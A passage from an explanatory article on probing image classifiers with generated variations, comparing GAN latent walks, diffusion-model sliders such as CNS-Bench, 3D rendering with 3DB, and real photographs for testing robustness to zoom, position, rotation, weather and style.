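| Worst-case latent changes | 80.4% | 96.6% |

Worst-case changes give a large gain over ordinary edits when there are few labelled photographs. The gain falls to 1.4 percentage points with the full set, but this still removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors. The older latent method did worse than ordinary edits in both columns. Yüksel and colleagues attribute this to its inexact encoder, which changes every photograph a little even when the code stays the same. That is plausible, but they left a separate test of exact encoding to future work.

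The flow doesn't need to be trained on the same dataset as the classifier. The team used a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, to help train a classifier of house numbers on 5% of the usual photographs. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 90.5%, compared with 86.9% using a flow trained on house numbers. If the benefit came mainly from realistic variations of house numbers, the house-number flow should have done better, so some of the benefit probably comes from more general changes in appearance.

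Training on worst-case latent changes also made the classifier more resistant to them. Its accuracy under these changes was 76.4%, compared with 58.8% after ordinary training, but it still made many errors. The same flow produced the training and test images, so the result may not carry over to another generator.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result with much less training. They retrained only the last layer of their eyeglasses classifier, on a mixture of 80% real photographs and 20% images from Detect. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. Because accuracy on real photographs had almost no room to improve, the experiment can't show whether the retraining would help in practice.

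None of these experiments trained a classifier on a named zoom, shift or rotation direction and then tested it on real photographs of small, off-centre or turned objects. In the closest result, from Jahanian, Puig and colleagues, small random latent moves worked slightly better than learned directions for training a vision model. If a classifier fails on small or off-centre objects, it therefore makes sense to start by resizing and shifting labelled photographs during training. Latent variations are worth adding when labelled photographs are scarce, or when the classifier fails on turns in depth, which warping a photograph cannot produce.

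## When to use diffusion models, 3D rendering or photographs instead

BigGAN dates from 2018, and diffusion models now produce more realistic pictures of most subjects. When Maryam and colleagues had people check images generated to test ImageNet classes, a diffusion model's images also kept their intended labels more often than BigGAN's. A tester may therefore want to repeat a zoom or rotation walk with a newer generator, but this is harder than it sounds. For exact sizes and angles, a 3D renderer or a camera is usually better.

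### Why diffusion models have no equivalent of a GAN's code

A GAN turns its code into a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model removes noise from a random grid over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which it decodes at the end. For a picture 512 pixels wide, its starting noise is a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 140 in BigGAN's code.

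A diffusion model's starting grid of noise has the same layout as the picture, so each number mostly affects one area. Adding a fixed vector to the grid therefore changes certain areas of the picture rather than a property such as the size of a dog. Many diffusion models also add more noise during generation, so the starting grid doesn't fully determine the image.

A diffusion model's denoising network contains useful directions, such as the pose directions of Anand and colleagues. However, the network's internal features change from step to step, and one earlier method had to compute new directions for every image. Rewording the prompt is no substitute, because it can't change the image by gradual amounts and often rearranges the whole picture.

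### How sliders restore gradual control

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, leave the noise alone and change the network's weights. They keep a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and learn a small addition:

W = W₀ + αBA.

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. If d and k are 1,000 and r is 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The tester chooses the scale α after training. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, a larger value strengthens the effect, and a negative value reverses it.

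An age slider needs three prompts, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". Training teaches the altered model to predict

ε(person) + η[ε(old person) − ε(young person)],

where ε is the noise that the original model predicts for a prompt and η sets the strength. To stop other properties from changing along with age, the training program repeats the comparison with added words, such as the names of different races.

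A slider can be trained on pairs of pictures instead of prompts. It learns to produce one picture of each pair at its negative setting and the other at its positive setting. A slider trained on faces with small and large eyes increased the average eye area 2.75-fold and changed little else in the pictures. A tester could try the same method for zoom by pairing photographs with enlarged copies, but enlarging a whole object changes much more of the picture than enlarging the eyes in a face.

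A slider's scale has the same weakness as the step size of a latent walk. *Measured Sliders* (2026) points out that slider scales share no unit, so equal settings can produce unequal changes. Its sliders use measurements of the finished image, such as brightness, contrast and colour temperature. For size or position, a tester can calibrate a slider with an object detector, as with a GAN. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers sliders that need no training.

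### CNS-Bench

*CNS-Bench* is the largest classifier test built on sliders. It uses 1,400 sliders, one trained for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts change the style to cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game or tattoo. The other six add snow, rain, fog, smog, dust or a sandstorm. Each class has its own sliders because the same shift looks different on different objects and usually comes with different surroundings.

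Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated the images at five severities, plus an unshifted version. After filtering, 192,168 images remained, with the same number at each level.

The filter runs four checks on each image and removes those that fail at least two. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with a description of the class, once with the shift in the description and once without. The other two compare the image's CLIP and DINOv2 features with those of the unshifted version.

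| Filter | Out-of-class images caught | Valid images lost |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text matching | 90% | 36% |
| Combined filter | 88% | 12% |

A user study found that about 1% of the images in the final set were still out of class.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. Each classifier's score is its loss of accuracy over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, so lower scores are better. Among networks of similar size, VMamba scored 0.574, the transformer DeiT3 0.610, the convolutional network ConvNeXt 0.686, ResNet-152 0.790 and an ordinary vision transformer 0.926. DeiT3 has essentially the same design as the ordinary transformer but a newer training recipe, so the recipe made more difference than the choice between the three best designs.

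Training without labels also helped. The ordinary transformer's score improved from 0.926 to 0.722 when its training began with a larger labelled dataset, and to 0.636 when it began with DINOv1, which learns from unlabelled images. Part of the second gain may come from the filter, which tends to keep images whose DINOv2 features stay stable.

The ranking sometimes changed with severity. In the painting style, for example, the ordinary transformer did better than the others on mild versions and worse on strong ones. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many images failed abruptly at one level of the cartoon style. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may have started labelling these images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

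To check realism, the researchers compared the generated weather with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs labelled by weather. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs from that set kept an accuracy near 95% on the generated images at mild severities, then declined at higher ones, most of all in fog. It was less accurate on the real bad-weather photographs than on the generated images at any severity. The researchers attribute this to other differences in the photographs, such as quality and image size, though the generated weather may also have been too easy.

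CNS-Bench doesn't test zoom, position or rotation. Its sliders are off for the first quarter of the steps, when the model sets the picture's layout, so that the object keeps its shape and position. A zoom slider would have to act during those early steps and would probably change the background too.

### Diffusion methods that control size, place or viewpoint

Other diffusion methods can control geometry, but none yet offers a general, calibrated zoom or rotation. According to *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025), earlier methods for properties such as orientation work for only one attribute or one category of object. The paper's method adds a strength setting to written editing instructions. This setting determines the extent of any edit that the underlying editor can already make.

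*FreeInsert* (2025) starts from a generated 3D model of the object. It renders the model at the chosen angle, pastes the result onto a background, and gives the diffusion model a depth map to follow. The 3D models are often crude, so the depth map controls only the overall shape. BoxDiff uses bounding boxes to constrain the size and position of objects. *PoseAdapter* (2026) presents a method for scenes with several objects.

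There is also evidence that diffusion models are poor at producing sizes and positions absent from their training data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 64-pixel-wide pictures of simple shapes. They gave each model the desired size, position or angle as a number and measured the result in the picture.

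| Property | Range in training | Correct on new values inside the range | Correct outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45 to 315 degrees | 100% | 68.0% |

The model drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. For positions outside the range, it sometimes drew several circles. The rotation average covers ten training runs that differed widely. Four handled every new angle almost perfectly, while three had errors above 30 degrees near the angle furthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't help.

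In models that controlled several properties at once, an out-of-range position could also spoil the size, rotation or shape, so a classifier's error on such an image might have nothing to do with position. Sethi and colleagues also asked eight existing text-to-image models for objects of particular sizes, and none produced the sizes requested. Testers who use a newer generator therefore still need to measure every movement, and the generator is unlikely to produce images far outside the range of its training images.

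### What 3D rendering offers

A renderer calculates a picture from a 3D model, a background, a light source and a camera position. The tester sets the angle and distance exactly and knows the class because it is the class of the 3D model. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a testing tool on this principle:

1. The tester supplies 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, along with a set of backgrounds.
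2. The tester chooses which properties to vary, such as rotation, position and zoom, and over what range.
3. A search program picks combinations, and the open-source renderer Blender draws them.
4. The classifier labels each picture, and the tool records the result with the exact settings.

Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Accuracy depended strongly on orientation and scale, though orientation mattered less for symmetrical objects such as tennis balls than for a drill. Accuracy also depended on combinations of factors. The classifier usually recognised an orange at twofold zoom but failed to do so in one mountain scene, a failure that separate tests of zoom and background would have missed.

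The renderer also records which part of the object each pixel shows, which helps to explain errors. The classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Most mugs in ImageNet contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied on the contents, and they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Adding coffee made "coffee mug" more likely, while adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket". A GAN walk could show that turning a mug causes errors, but changing only the contents would be much harder.

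The main difficulty with 3D rendering is finding or making the models. A single model is weak evidence about the rest of its class, and some models are unrepresentative. On a plain white background in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the rendered mug only 13% of the time and the bowl 18%, compared with 42% and 84% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. It recognised the rendered lemon every time. The tester therefore needs a baseline for each model before blaming an error on the pose.

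Blender doesn't provide gradients, so the search has to use trial and error. A tester who needs gradients can instead use a differentiable renderer, which calculates how a small change in pose would affect each pixel.

### People and networks on unusual poses

Rendering also allows a fair comparison between people and AI models, because both can be tested on exactly the same poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used 3D objects from 51 ImageNet classes, rendered without a background. People and AI models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

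| Viewer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain their errors. The choice of poses explains some of the errors. The researchers picked nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. The five networks scored 54% on those poses and 80% on the rest. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups to match would raise the networks' overall score from 67% to about 76%. The gap to people is still large,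 but for a typical pose it is smaller than the 67% score suggests.

This selection may also be why an earlier study, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), seems more optimistic. It describes very large networks trained on very large datasets as quite robust. It adds that ordinary data augmentation, which edits training images, is not an easy fix for unusual poses, and that collecting enough photographs of them would be impractical.

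### Multimodal models in 2026

Several recent tests cover models that accept both pictures and text, but most measure whether the model recognizes the rotation, not the object. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen models all named the object in rotated photographs with 100% accuracy. This test was easy because the models were also given the upright photograph and chose from seven names. When asked whether one photograph was a rotated copy of the other, GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3%, no better than guessing.

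The same study shrank letters to as little as a tenth of their size. Every model scored above 95% on familiar English letters, but between 74% and 83% on characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Good results on familiar objects may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Even strong models struggle to tell which way a picture has been turned. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. People averaged more than 97% accuracy. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that models could recognise a rotated picture but could not predict from the original how it would look.

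*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses turntable photographs of 73 products to test turns in depth. GPT-5.4 detected whether a product had turned in 97.9% of cases. At classifying the turn as small, medium or large, it scored 53.1%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Three open models that the researchers examined more closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees as the exact angle at least 92% of the time.

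These results show that a vision-language model is a poor substitute for a pose estimator when calibrating a rotation walk. They mostly concern equivariance rather than invariance. A model that misjudges a chair's angle can still recognise the chair, so the results don't show that current models misclassify turned objects.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to score consistency in current models. It groups 544 easy questions into families of four close variants and counts a family as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly on four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and solved 92.4% of the families. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. An AI judge classed 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position,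 direction or path.

The variants change names, wording or layout, so they don't test pose or zoom. The scoring still applies to latent walks, because the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right corresponds to the share of walks that finish without an error. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families. Its actual share is higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

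### Confirming a failure with photographs

A failure on generated images matters more if it also occurs on real ones. Leclerc and colleagues checked whether 3DB's results also hold for photographs by rebuilding its scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They then photographed the real object in the same position, using a phone app to line up the camera. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the renderings were failures, unrelated results would have agreed only 50% of the time. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose surfaces are hard to render.

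An object from a GAN doesn't exist, so nobody can photograph that exact scene. A tester can still check the pattern, for example that a classifier fails on mugs at half their usual area:

1. Collect at least ten different mugs, so that one odd mug can't decide the result.
2. Photograph each one at its usual size, with the same background and light throughout.
3. Repeat the photograph from 1.41 times the distance, which halves the mug's area in the picture. For position, aim the camera slightly to one side. For rotation, use a turntable with marked angles.
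4. Include as many sizes or angles at which the GAN test predicted success as ones at which it predicted failure.
5. Compare the classifier's errors on the two groups of photographs.

If errors are clearly more common in the second group, the generator's artefacts can't be the whole explanation. If they aren't, the original failure may have come from the generator, or the photographed mugs may differ too much from the generated ones.

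For rotation in depth, suitable photographs may already exist. Amazon Berkeley Objects, the collection that Wang and colleagues used, has 72 views of each scanned product, 5 degrees apart. It should be the first place to look if it covers the class being tested.

### Which source to choose

A GAN walk is still a reasonable choice for a quick search across many ImageNet classes, especially when the search needs gradients. For weather and style, a diffusion model with sliders is better. For rigid objects with good 3D models, rendering should replace the GAN walk, because it gives exact sizes and angles and avoids most label checks. Photographs are the best way to confirm results from all three methods.

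| Need | GAN walk | Diffusion model | 3D rendering | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact geometry | Only after measurement; limited range | Only after measurement; models often ignore requested sizes | Exact angle, distance and position | Exact with a turntable and measured distances |
| Realism | Falls as the walk gets longer | High, especially for weather and style | Depends on the 3D model; weaker for metal | Highest |
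| Many classes | 1,000 with BigGAN | Very many, though each may need its own sliders | Needs at least one 3D model per class | Slow to collect |
| Gradients for a search | Easy, through a single pass | Expensive, through many steps | Only with a differentiable renderer | None for pose or distance |
| Cost | Cheap images; people must check labels | Slower images, slider training and label checks | High at first, then low per image | High labour for every new object |
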